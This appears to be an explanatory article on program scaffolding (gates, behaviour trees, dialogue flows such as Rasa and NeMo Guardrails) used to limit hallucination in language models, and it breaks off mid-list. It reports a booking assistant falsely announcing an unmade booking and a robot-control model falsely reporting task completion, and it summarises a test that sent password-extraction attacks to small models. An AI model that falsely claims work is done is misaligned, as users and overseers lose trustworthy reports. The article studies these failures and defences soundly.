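# Deterministic scaffolding for limiting hallucination in language-model outputs

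## Why language models fabricate and how outside controls act on them

Deterministic scaffolding is ordinary program logic that surrounds a large language model and controls what goes into the model, when it runs and what happens to its output. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and produces more text. Its best-known fault is hallucination, or fabrication, which is output that states something false or unsupported as fact. Developers build scaffolding for many purposes, including limiting hallucination.

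*FLOWAGENT* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when a model runs a procedure by itself. A patient asks a clinic's booking assistant for an appointment. The assistant discusses departments and times with her, then tells her the appointment is booked, although no program ever sent a request to the booking system.

### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process, called sampling, repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the reply. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model simply as a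 probability distribution over sequences of tokens.

If an assistant's reply so far reads "Your appointment is now", the model will give the token "booked" a high probability because similar conversations in its training text usually end that way. It does this without checking the clinic's appointment database. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026) describes this as predicting plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts. The sentence will be fluent because its grammar and tone recur in millions of training examples, but it is true only if the database contains the booking.

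Kalai and Vempala note that any model that gives every possible string some probability, as most do, must sometimes produce a false one. That result is trivial, but it is harder to explain how often to expect this and why years of work have not ended it.

### Why training leaves falsehoods in

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a lower limit on the error rate of a model fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, which fits the model to a very large body of text. They make the generous assumption that this text contains no errors at all. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and then imagine a sorting test in which half the items are valid texts and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|,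 where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training text each put on the texts that the model rates above the threshold. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities. When both terms are small, the rate at which a model generates falsehoods must be at least about twice its error rate in sorting true statements from false ones. Where the facts follow no pattern, sorting is close to chance, so this lower bound approaches 100%.

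Birthdays and dissertation titles are facts of that sort. For these, the paper gives a more concrete figure: the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning comes from an estimator by Alan Turing, which uses the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss capitals of countries, which appear many times. Whether a particular patient has an appointment on Thursday is harder for a model than any birthday, because that fact did not exist when training ended.

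The theorem covers pretrained models that stay calibrated. Kalai and colleagues note that it does not prove that every system must hallucinate. A program that has a table of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, does not hallucinate. It is useless as a general model of language, but it may be enough for a clinic that only needs to give out its opening hours. Much scaffolding amounts to building such a program for the part of a job it can handle.

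Later stages of training should teach a model to admit ignorance, but this has only partly worked. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the shortfall to how tests are scored. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while abstention (declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient) scores zero, so any guess that might be right is better than abstaining. Of ten widely used benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points.

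The evidence that accuracy scores lead developers to select models that guess is indirect but suggestive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. On accuracy, o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. The researchers also applied a simple outside procedure to four leading models of the time. The procedure generates two independent answers, has the same model judge whether they agree, and abstains if they do not. Errors fell for all four models, but so did the number of right answers, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected the procedure.

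Newer models answer more factual questions correctly, but they still face a trade-off between answering and abstaining. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 79% of questions answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of knowledge. On an earlier snapshot of the firm's leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, went to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that almost certainly achieved it by declining most of the questions it could not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 led that earlier table on accuracy with 67% and had a net score of 43. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly and declined only about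 9%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same trade-off. The model abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

### Three kinds of error

Factual tests like these measure one kind of error, false statements about the world. The clinic assistant makes this error if it writes that the clinic opens on Sundays when the clinic is closed that day.

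A statement can also lack support in the source the model was supposed to use. Suppose the program gives the model a leaflet on blood tests that mentions fasting but not for how long, and the reply includes an instruction to fast for eight hours. Eight hours may well be right, but the leaflet does not support it, so the reply is still a fault if the clinic promised answers from its own leaflets.

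Output can also be off-script, meaning that it falls outside the task or procedure the designer set. For example, a patient asks a clinic's booking assistant for a Thursday appointment, and it advises her on her medication. Even if the advice is sound, the clinic would not want it from a booking tool.

The three overlap but are not the same. A faithful summary of an outdated leaflet is fully supported but false. An announcement of a booking that was never made is all three, because it is untrue, nothing in the session record supports it, and it comes before the step that should precede it. Researchers often use different categories. Kalai and colleagues, for instance, follow earlier taxonomies in separating *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from *extrinsic* ones, which contradict the training data or outside reality. Their intrinsic example is a request to count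 the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", to which DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The prompt contained everything needed for the right answer, so giving a model the correct text does not guarantee a correct reply.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over a false statement by its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, just after his grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the same website which said that the policy did not apply once travel was complete. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission" and held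 the company responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages.

The Air Canada chatbot's reply was on topic and came at a sensible moment in the conversation, so a control that only kept the chatbot to its task would have let it through. Comparing the reply with the linked page would have caught the error. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reports that an Air Canada spokesperson said the chatbot dated from before generative AI was available, so the case was not an AI hallucination, though some observers took it for one.

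### Five points where a program can act

A developer can try to prevent such errors by writing rules into the prompt. Those rules are more text for the model to continue, and they shift its probabilities without closing off any output. Scaffolding works from outside. It is code that runs before, between, during or after the model's turns, and it can act at five points:

- Whether the model speaks at all. The program tests a condition before it calls the model. If a patient's message mentions chest pain, the clinic's program can show an emergency number and never run the model. A condition of this kind is a gate, and behaviour trees, which re-check a whole tree of conditions at short intervals, are one way to organise many of them.
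- Which step comes next. The program keeps the list of steps and the permitted moves between them, so a conversation cannot get from choosing a time to confirming it without passing through the booking.
- What content the model may use. The program can fetch a passage from the clinic's leaflets and put it in the prompt, or it can limit replies to sentences that staff have approved in advance.
- What form the words take. While the model generates, the program can block every token that would break a required format, so that the date field always holds a date.
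- Whether the output goes out. The program can compare the finished reply with the booking record and hold it back if the two disagree.

These controls are not interchangeable. The ones relevant to the false booking are those over the order of steps and over release. Better leaflets would not stop it, and neither would a format rule, because "Thursday, 10:30" is a well-formed time even though the appointment does not exist.

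Shi and colleagues built the first of these for a hospital booking assistant. Each step in their system has a list of preconditions. Telling the user the result requires the registration call, which requires a search for open appointments, and so on back to the choice of hospital. In one sample session, the user asks the assistant to skip ahead to the result of the appointment. If the model tries to answer at once, the program checks the proposed step against the list, rejects it because the registration call has not run, and sends the reason back to the model, which tries again. The system also gives the model advance hints about which steps are unavailable. Shi and colleagues class these hints as soft control because the model can still go against them, while the later rejection is the hard constraint.

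How well a gate like this works depends on what it tests. Registration can fail, for example because someone else has just taken the slot. If the gate checks only whether the call took place, the assistant can still announce a booking that was never made. The program has to check the status the booking system returned, and ideally it should also copy the doctor and the time from that response.

### What "deterministic" covers

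A process is deterministic if it always gives the same result for the same input and state. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) write a step in such a process as s(k+1) = f(s(k), x(k)), where the current state s(k) and the input x(k) determine the next state. The gate in the booking example is deterministic. If the registration call has not run, the gate always refuses, whatever the patient types.

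The gate does not make the model behind it deterministic. A developer can remove the variation that comes from sampling by always taking the most likely token, but hosted models still vary. The server processes requests from many users in batches, and changes in how they are grouped can slightly change the rounding in the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one is chosen, and two replies to the same prompt may differ from that token on.

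Mandl and colleagues allow this variation within a bounded region and apply a fixed check to the result before it leaves that region. Before the run, the developer decides which properties of the result matter and what conditions they must meet, and the check examines only those properties. Two confirmations with different wording but the same doctor, date and time count as equivalent. If one run proposes Thursday and another Friday, both can pass if both slots are open.

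Such controls can still reduce the variation, though not dependably. In an experiment by Dhage on repeated agent runs in regulated tasks, cited by Mandl and colleagues, restricting the steps, forcing the choice of tool and validating the output had mixed effects on whether the runs matched. Most configurations became fully reproducible only when the program also validated the model's plan before any tool call.

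A completely reproducible system can still give false answers. A table of stored answers, for example, returns the same reply to the same question every time, whether or not it is true. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the tribunal's decision does not settle how Air Canada's chatbot worked, and that it may have matched keywords to pre-written replies, in which case the error could have come from an inaccurate or outdated script. A developer who asked such a chatbot about bereavement fares a hundred times would have got the same reply each time, and would have had to check the airline's policy page to learn that it was false.

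## Behaviour trees that decide when a model may speak

A gate on a single fact, such as not calling the model unless the booking is confirmed, takes one line of code. A clinic assistant needs several such gates, some more urgent than others, and must test them again whenever the patient types something or the booking system replies. A behaviour tree arranges these gates and the actions they control in order of priority, and the program works through the tree from the top each time to decide what the agent should do.

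Behaviour trees come from computer games. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, explain that walking and grasping are hard research problems for a robot but trivial in a virtual world, so game programmers were the first to have many abilities to coordinate. Roboticists adopted the trees later, and designers of talking agents took them from robotics.

### How a tree runs

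The program starts each run by sending a signal, called a tick, to the root of the tree, and the tick passes down from parent to child. A node that receives a tick returns one of three values to its parent: success, failure, or running, which means it has not finished yet. Leaves test conditions or perform actions. A condition leaf returns success or failure at once, while an action leaf may return running for many ticks in a row.

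The nodes above the leaves choose which child to tick next. A sequence ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that does not return success, so it succeeds only if they all do. A selector, sometimes called a fallback or priority node, ticks its children in the same order but stops at the first one that does not fail. A decorator has a single child and changes how that child runs. The robot planner in *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) uses decorators to repeat an action a set number of times, retry it until it succeeds, or delay it.

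In pseudocode, leaving out decorators, the whole algorithm is short:

```
function tick(node):
    if node is a sequence:
        for each child, left to right:
            result = tick(child)
            if result is not SUCCESS: return result
        return SUCCESS
    if node is a selector:
        for each child, left to right:
            result = tick(child)
            if result is not FAILURE: return result
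        return FAILURE
    return node.run(blackboard)      # a condition or an action
```

The blackboard in the last line is a shared store of named values that every node can read and write. Nodes pass each other only ticks and return values, so anything else they need to share, such as the patient's last message or the appointment time, goes on the blackboard.

### A booking in three ticks

A small tree for the clinic's booking assistant could look like this:

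```
selector
    sequence
        condition: message mentions chest pain
        action:    show the emergency number
    sequence
        condition: patient has chosen a slot
        selector
            condition: booking status is "confirmed"
            action:    send the booking request and wait
        action:    MODEL writes the confirmation
    action: ask for a time, in fixed words
```

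Suppose a patient has just asked for Thursday at 10:30. The program has written that slot on the blackboard, and the booking status is still empty.

On tick 1, the top selector tries the emergency branch. The message does not mention chest pain, so the condition and its sequence fail, and the selector moves on to the booking branch. The patient has chosen a slot, so the first condition there succeeds. The booking status is not "confirmed", so the inner selector ticks its second child, which sends the request and returns running. The sequence stops there, and the whole tree returns running without the program having called the model.

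**Tick 2** comes a tenth of a second later, when the booking system is still working and the patient has typed "So am I booked?" The tick follows the same path as before. The request leaf has already sent its request, so it sends nothing and returns `running`. The patient's question makes no difference because the only condition that reads her message checks it for chest pain.

By **tick 3**, the booking system has replied, and the code that receives the reply has written the status "confirmed", the doctor and the time on the blackboard. The booking condition now succeeds, so the inner selector succeeds without ticking the request leaf, and the sequence reaches its last child, where the program calls the model. This leaf returns running while the model generates and success once the message has gone out. The program then ends the session.

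If someone else had taken the slot, the request leaf would have cleared it from the blackboard and returned failure. The failure would have passed up to the top selector, which would have prompted the patient for another time. The request leaf is designed never to return success, because sending a request must not be enough for the tree to reach the model.

A model may need several seconds to write its message, and in that time the program checks the tree from the top dozens of times, once per tick. If the patient types that her chest hurts while the model is writing, the emergency branch takes over and the program halts the model. This helps only if the leaf holds its text back until the message is complete, because words already on her screen stay there.

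Ögren and Sprague define precisely what such a gate guarantees. They treat each subtree as a function of the state of the world, x, and write S₁ and S₂ for the sets of states in which the first and second children of a sequence return success. The sequence runs its second child only when x is in S₁, and it succeeds only when x is in both S₁ and S₂. In the clinic's tree, the program can therefore start the model only when the patient has chosen a slot and the status is "confirmed". The patient cannot get around this by rephrasing her messages, provided that no other code calls the model and that the blackboard is up to date.

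The chest-pain gate can let a patient through to booking even after she mentions chest pain. If the action that shows the emergency number fails, for example because of a display error, the emergency sequence returns failure and the top selector moves on to the booking branch. To prevent this, the designer must either make sure that the action cannot fail or repeat the chest-pain test at the start of the booking branch.

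The tree's guarantee does not cover the wording either. Once the leaf runs, the model samples tokens as usual, and it may write "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday" or wrongly tell the patient to fast for eight hours. The leaf still returns success, because it reports only that a message was sent. A stored template filled in from the blackboard would be safer than a model for a sentence this predictable.

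### A robot that waits for its listener

Axelsson and Skantze (2019), in *Modelling Adaptive Presentations in Human-Robot Interaction using Behaviour Trees*, used a behaviour tree to run live spoken interaction, which as far as they knew had not been done before. Their robot, a talking head called Furhat, presented a painting to one visitor at a time. A person explaining a picture keeps checking that the listener is paying attention, can hear, understands, and accepts what they are told. Axelsson and Skantze made each of these checks a subtree and put the leaf that speaks after all of them. The program ran the tree ten times a second, and the robot spoke only when a run reached that last leaf without any earlier leaf returning "running". If a visitor looked away, the robot restarted its sentence. If the visitor seemed not to understand a line, the robot searched its script for other lines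 that explained it.

The tree controlled only the timing and choice of lines. People had written all the lines in advance, so the robot could not fabricate anything. A human operator behind the scenes also did the hardest part of the checking, tagging the visitor's reactions as positive or negative evidence of hearing, attention and acceptance.

Thirty people each heard two five-minute presentations, one on a painting by Bellini and one on Bruegel's *Great Tower of Babel*. The robot adapted to the listener's feedback in one presentation, and in the other it ignored all feedback and behaved as if everything was going well. Technical problems reduced the analysis to 28 people. They rated the adaptive robot higher in five of ten categories, including how lifelike and how safe it seemed, and Axelsson and Skantze conclude that it was more engaging. Scores on a quiz after each presentation did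 not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.449), but people varied so much in how much they remembered that a study of this size could easily have missed a modest effect.

Axelsson and Skantze expected to replace the simple parts with better ones without changing the tree, and they did so four years later in *Do You Follow?* (2023). A trained classifier replaces the human operator, and the script is gone. The tree still runs ten times a second, but now it picks facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked statements, and GPT-3 puts them into words. For instance, GPT-3 turns the entries for a death year and a cause of death into a sentence saying that the commander of the French army died in 1584 from malaria. The 43 participants again preferred the adaptive version, but it had only partial effects on learning.

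In this version the robot could say something false. The tree decides which facts GPT-3 receives and when, but GPT-3 can add to them from what it learned about history in training. Axelsson and Skantze acknowledge in a follow-up, *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023), that they had not separately evaluated how GPT-3 turned the facts into sentences. The robot study therefore gives no figure for how often the sentences departed from the facts.

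### Why designers moved away from state machines

The usual alternative to a behaviour tree is a finite state machine, the design behind dialogue flows. It consists of states and arrows that show which state can follow which. The arrows are part of the states, so whoever writes one state has to know about the others, whereas a subtree only has to return whether it succeeded. Ögren and Sprague point out that N states have N² possible transitions, so a machine with 20 states has 400 possible transitions.

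Wijekoon, Corsar and Wiratunga (2022), in *Behaviour Trees for Creating Conversational Explanation Experiences*, apply this reasoning to dialogue. Their chatbot explains the output of other AI systems, for example to a clinician who wants to know why a program marked an X-ray as showing a fracture. They first drew the conversation as a state diagram, but its fixed transitions allowed only a few paths, and any change to the design meant large changes to the code. In their behaviour tree, a clinician can interrupt an explanation to disagree or ask something else, and condition nodes direct the conversation to the right subtree. The program can also use a different explanation subtree for a loan applicant than for a trainee loan officer without changing the rest of the tree.

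This flexibility takes more computing time because many nodes in a tree must be ready to run at any moment, whereas a state machine only has to consider the transitions out of its current state. Wijekoon and colleagues reduce the load by putting a condition at the front of each subtree, so that the program tests one node instead of all those behind it, but they say the tree still takes considerably more computing time. They support their case with worked examples and do not measure the two designs against each other.

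The available measurements come from robotics. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) gave a mobile robot the same low-level skills under both designs and had it fetch and deliver objects. The robot behaved the same either way, but the designs differed in maintenance. Adding or removing a behaviour takes constant effort in a tree, while in a state machine that can recover from faults the effort grows with the number of states. Trees are not simpler at the start, though. By the paper's formulas, a task with M actions needs about 7M − 1 elements as a tree and about 5M + 4 as a state machine, plus extra links if some states connect to all the others. *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees* (2022) also found state machines more intuitive to write. A state machine may well be the better choice for a short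 script that rarely changes.

Trees can also fail because they recheck everything on each tick. Iovino and colleagues describe a robot whose tree checks whether the robot is at the delivery point before checking whether it is holding the cube. The robot drives to the delivery point, finds that it has no cube and sets off to fetch one. As soon as it moves, the first condition fails, so it drives back, and it repeats this indefinitely unless someone has limited the number of ticks. Swapping the two conditions fixes the problem.

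### Dendron and the model in a leaf

Behaviour trees do not require a language model, but *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (Kelley, 2024) introduced Dendron, a Python library that puts one in the leaves. The model can be an action, which reads a prompt from the blackboard and writes its output back, or a condition. For a condition, the designer supplies a question and a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no, and specifies which answers count as success. The program then compares the probabilities that the model gives to those answers. Kelley lists hallucination first among the weaknesses of language models that make such structure necessary, but none of the three case studies that illustrate the library measures it.

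The first is a spoken chat agent. One condition keeps the chat model from running until the human has said something new. Another uses a model to detect whether the human is saying goodbye, so the agent can recognise "peace out!" as well as "goodbye". The first condition prevents the agent from talking out of turn, but the chat model's output goes to the speech synthesiser unchecked. Kelley reports no measurements for this agent.

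The second agent inspects bus stops and street signs for damage. The tree asks a vision-language model whether an object needs repair only after an object detector has found something relevant in the picture. On about 300 photographs, the verdicts were right 94% of the time. The agent found 84% of the damaged objects and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of the sound ones. About two thirds of the pictures showed sound infrastructure, so an agent that always answered "no repair needed" would have scored about 67%. Calling a broken shelter sound is a false statement, so these error rates come close to measuring fabrication. But Kelley scored only the verdicts, not the accompanying descriptions, and did not run the vision model without the tree, so we cannot tell whether the tree helped.

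Only the third case study has such a comparison. Kelley put a password in the prompts of six small models, told them not to reveal it, and sent each one 120 messages designed to extract it. On their own, the models kept the secret in 23% to 80% of attempts. Kelley then added a condition in front of the answering leaf. In it, the same model judged whether the message was a request for the password or the prompt, and if so, a separate leaf handled the message. With this condition, the models kept the secret in 96% to 100% of attempts.

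This is a large improvement, and it shows that a model can often recognise an attack that would otherwise succeed against it. The tree guarantees that the answering leaf stays closed when the condition returns "attack", but that result depends on a model's classification, so Kelley goes too far in calling the improvement strong evidence that trees can provide safety guarantees. When Kelley used the best of the six classifiers as the gate for the other models, one of them, OpenHermes, fell from 97.5% to 55.8%, and Kelley could not explain why. The final test also contained only attacks, so a gate that blocked every message would have scored 100%. Mistral-7B did score 100% with itself as the gate, but it may simply have been blocking nearly everything, since in a separate test it was barely better than chance at telling attacks from harmless requests.

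### Calling the model only when the rules run out

In Dendron's chat agent, the model handles every turn of the conversation. A designer can also put the model in front of the tree. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 reads a typed command and activates the matching behaviour of a drone or a walking robot, with an average accuracy of about 94% from command to execution. A misread command can start the wrong behaviour, and the tree can only check whether that behaviour is feasible. The robotics practitioners interviewed for *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) expect the tree to keep organising the work, while models in its leaves carry out larger pieces of it, such as a complete grasp. They also want some intelligent component above the tree to interpret the mission.

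Asad, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Framework for Responsive and Explainable Robotic Assistance with Intention Prediction*, keep the model near the bottom of the tree. Their system, AURA, controls a robot arm that helps a person at a workbench without waiting for instructions. Its decision engine is a selector with five branches in order of priority:

1. safety rules that abort the current action
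2. timers, gestures and spoken requests
3. robot skills whose preconditions are met
4. a call to the language model
5. waiting

The fourth branch runs only when two skills are eligible at once, a gesture or remark fits no rule, or the system is unsure what the person is doing. Asad and colleagues cite cost, delay and unpredictability as reasons for not sending every decision to a model. An operator can also switch to a model-only mode or to a tree-only mode, in which the robot asks a clarifying question instead of calling the model.

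Asad and colleagues do not report running the same task in all three modes, which would show what the restriction achieves. In their main industrial test, in which the robot helped to lay up sheets of fibreglass with resin, they left the model branch unused so that they could trace errors to perception. They also measured how closely the robot's help matched a human operator's choices and timing, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a tea-making task with six expected interventions, the score ranged from 0.447 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 0.741 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash-Lite triggered two to three times as many interventions as it should have.

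A deterministic tree could still go wrong here because a model supplies much of its input. The rule for fetching the resin, for example, fires when the bottle is in storage and nobody has added resin yet, but a vision-language model judges from video whether anybody has added it. Such misreadings also carry over into later readings. In another test, on a recording of someone making tea, Asad and colleagues found that the model scored 0.669 on F1, a measure that counts both missed and spurious detections, when given its own previous reading of the situation as context, and 0.834 when given the true previous state.

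AURA has no reported hallucination rate either, but one side experiment comes close to measuring one. A person puts a cup in a microwave and shuts the door, which hides the cup for the next 66 frames of video. AURA's tracker follows a fixed rule and keeps the cup's last known location, which is correct unless someone moves the cup while it is hidden. Asad and colleagues also asked several vision-language models where the cup was, one frame at a time. Only one model ever answered correctly, and it did so in 26% of the frames.

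### Conditions that a model judges

*From Dialogue to Execution* goes further and uses a model to check every condition. After each action, a vision-language model compares pictures taken before and after, then answers yes or no to questions such as whether the strawberry is in the blender. This lets a designer write conditions that no simple sensor could test. But the gate is only as reliable as the model's answers, and the tree has no way to distinguish a wrong "yes" from a right one.

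Frequent ticking can make this worse. Suppose a model judges a condition ten times a second and wrongly returns success 1% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error within ten seconds would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and one is enough to start the speaking leaf. Real errors are not independent, since a model usually gives the same answer to the same input, but small changes in the input can still cause new errors. It is safer to ask the model once per event and store the answer on the blackboard. *From Dialogue to Execution* similarly asks only after an action has ended, and AURA runs its decision engine only when its record of the situation changes.

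Wake and Wagle (2026), in *SharedKV-BT*, published in October, let the model choose but not judge whether its choice worked. Each node of their tree gives the model a short list of options that make sense at that step. The model writes no free text. The program computes a score for each option c from its m tokens,

s(c) = (1/m) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens of c)

and takes the highest. Dividing by m keeps short options from winning merely because they are short. The "shared KV" of the name is a way of processing the common part of the prompt only once, which made decisions 2.4 to 4.2 times as fast as generating them token by token from the same lists.

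The main experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to control a simulated robot that sorts four groceries into bins. The model chose either from a short list of options for the current step or from a long list of every skill, object and destination. On 120 saved situations, the short lists raised the share of correct decisions from 75% to 94%. In complete runs, the robot sorted all four items in 18 of 30 attempts with the short lists and in none of 30 with the long ones. With the long lists, the model kept choosing to pick up an object that the robot was already holding. The program rejected all 90 of these choices, so the robot took no wrong actions but made no further progress.

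The 94% comes from the published order of the options, which was the best of the seven orders Wake and Wagle tried. Accuracy with the short lists fell as low as 75% under the others, but was still higher than with the long list under every order. Wake and Wagle also note that hiding the unsuitable options from the long list can have the same effect without a tree.

Their other result is more relevant to the false booking, where the assistant announced a step that had not happened. Wake and Wagle let the model signal that a task was complete, but the tree moved on only if a separate check of the simulator confirmed it. Over 120 runs of four manipulation tasks, the model reported completion eight times. Seven of those reports were false, and the check blocked all seven. In a replay of 15 saved decisions from a stacking task, 10 would have ended the task too early without the check.

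The model in Wake and Wagle's study chose from a fixed list and wrote no free text, so they did not measure hallucination in free text. The model could not name an object that was not on the list, but it could still pick the wrong one, and letting it abstain did not make it reliable. With "abstain" as an extra choice, it correctly rejected the list in 28 of 30 cases with no valid option, but it found the right answer in only 17 of the 30 cases that had one.

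The completion check worked so well partly because it could read the simulator's internal state, which a robot in a real kitchen cannot do. A clinic's booking system, by contrast, stores the status of each appointment, so a condition can read it without a model. The chest-pain condition is harder to check, because a keyword test misses the patient who writes that her left arm hurts and she cannot catch her breath, and a model that judges her message will sometimes be wrong.

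## Dialogue flows that decide the next step

A dialogue flow is a graph of steps with permitted transitions between them. The program stores the current step in a variable outside the model. When the patient writes something or another system replies, the program checks the transitions out of that step and follows the one whose condition holds. A behaviour tree, by contrast, starts again from the top on every tick to work out what the agent should do.

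A clinic's booking flow might go from choosing a department to choosing a time, sending the request and confirming. The program stores the current step in a variable. If a patient at "choose a time" asks whether she is booked, the program asks her for a time, because no transition leads from that step to "confirm". A model that runs the same procedure from its prompt has no such variable, so it has to infer the current step from the transcript on each turn and may get it wrong.

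The graph cannot read the patient's message or write a reply, so the designer has to decide how much of that work to give the model. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the chatbot company Rasa in which the model only reads the messages. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia in which the model usually writes the replies too. *Agent Script* (Salesforce, 2026) explains a language for programming the business-software company's Agentforce agents, in which the developer chooses how much to leave to the model for each decision.

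| | Rasa | NeMo Guardrails | Agent Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The conversation, the available flows and the values still missing | The conversation and examples of labelled messages | Instructions and actions that fit the current state |
| What the model returns | Short commands | A label for the message, the next step if no flow applies, and the reply | An action or a reply |
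| Who writes the reply | People, in advance | Usually the model | Usually the model |
| What the program rules out | Skipped steps and free-text claims by the model | A different next step once a flow matches | Actions whose conditions do not hold |

### Rasa: the model translates and the program acts

A Rasa flow lists only what the task itself requires. In simplified form, the paper's longer example for a bank transfer looks like this:

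```
transfer_money
    collect recipient
    collect amount
    check the balance
        too low:   say so, clear the amount, go back to "collect amount"
    collect confirmation
        no:        say the transfer is cancelled, end
    send the transfer
        succeeded: say it is complete
        failed:    say it failed
```

Each "collect" step asks the customer for a value and stores it in a slot, which is a named variable. The model reads the conversation and translates the latest message into commands, usually one to three, but never runs the steps itself. There are only seven commands: start a flow, cancel a flow, set a slot, ask which of several tasks the customer means, answer from a knowledge base, make small talk, and hand over to a human. The program validates the commands, updates the slots and runs the flow until it needs more input from the customer.

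In one of the paper's test conversations, a customer writes that he wants to transfer money. The model translates this as `StartFlow(transfer_money)`, and the program sends the first stored question, asking who should get the money. The answers "John" and "$100" each become a command that fills a slot. The program then asks him to confirm a transfer of $100 to John.

Instead of saying yes or no, he types "Ah, scratch that, I meant $110". The command for this is `SetSlot(amount, 110)`. Since the amount already had a value, the program treats the new one as a correction and runs a repair pattern, a ready-made flow for conversations that leave the expected path. The pattern announces the new amount and returns to the confirmation question, which now shows $110. The customer says yes, and the program sends the transfer.

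The developer did not have to define any transitions for this detour, because Rasa supplies patterns for corrections, interruptions, cancellations and unclear requests that work with every flow. If the customer asks for his balance halfway through the transfer, the program puts the balance flow above the transfer on a stack, finishes it and resumes the transfer. This avoids much of the growth in transitions that led Wijekoon and colleagues to give up their state diagram.

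The model wrote none of the sentences the customer read. "Your transfer is complete" is a stored template on a branch that the program enters only if the bank's system has reported success. A clinic assistant with the same design could announce a booking that was never made only if the booking system reported one wrongly or the developer put the template on the wrong branch. Bocklisch and colleagues also argue that a malicious user cannot override the business logic, because no command can edit or delete a running flow. Such a user can still try to get the model to issue any command on the list.

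Two optional components let the model write responses. One answers general questions from retrieved documents. The other rephrases templates to suit the conversation, for example by turning "I can't help you with that" into a sentence about adding users to a card. Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the new wording may not keep the exact meaning, and leave the developer to decide whether that is acceptable.

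They tested the design on an assistant for a travel-rewards bank account, with GPT-4 as the translator. For comparison, they built a second version in Rasa's older style, in which a classifier assigns each message to one of a fixed list of intents, such as "replace card". The new version passed 68 of 71 test conversations, and the old one passed 34. The old style had particular trouble with messages that depend on context. If the assistant asks whether a traveller is flying economy and she answers "sadly", GPT-4 can translate that as yes, but the word doesn't naturally fit any one intent.

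The team developed both versions with these 71 tests as a guide, so neither score predicts performance on new conversations. The tests also vary what customers do, not how they phrase it. The experiment shows that GPT-4 interpreted what these customers said better than a classifier did, but it doesn't measure how much fabrication the flow prevents, because neither version let a language model run the procedure by itself.

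### NeMo Guardrails: flows beside a model that writes

In NeMo Guardrails, developers write flows in a language called Colang, and the toolkit runs them alongside a model that talks to the user. A flow is a sequence of labelled messages. One flow might specify that when a user asks about politics, the bot says it cannot answer. Each label, which Rebedea and colleagues call a canonical form, is a short English phrase that stands for the meaning of a message.

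The toolkit handles each message in three stages:

1. The model labels the message. Its prompt contains the conversation so far and the developer's examples that are most similar to the new message, with their labels.
2. The program looks for a flow that continues from that label and takes the next step from it. If no flow does, the model makes up a next step by analogy. If the developer has written a flow for booking bus tickets, for instance, the model should produce something similar for a user who wants a flight.
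3. The model writes the reply, with the chosen step in its prompt.

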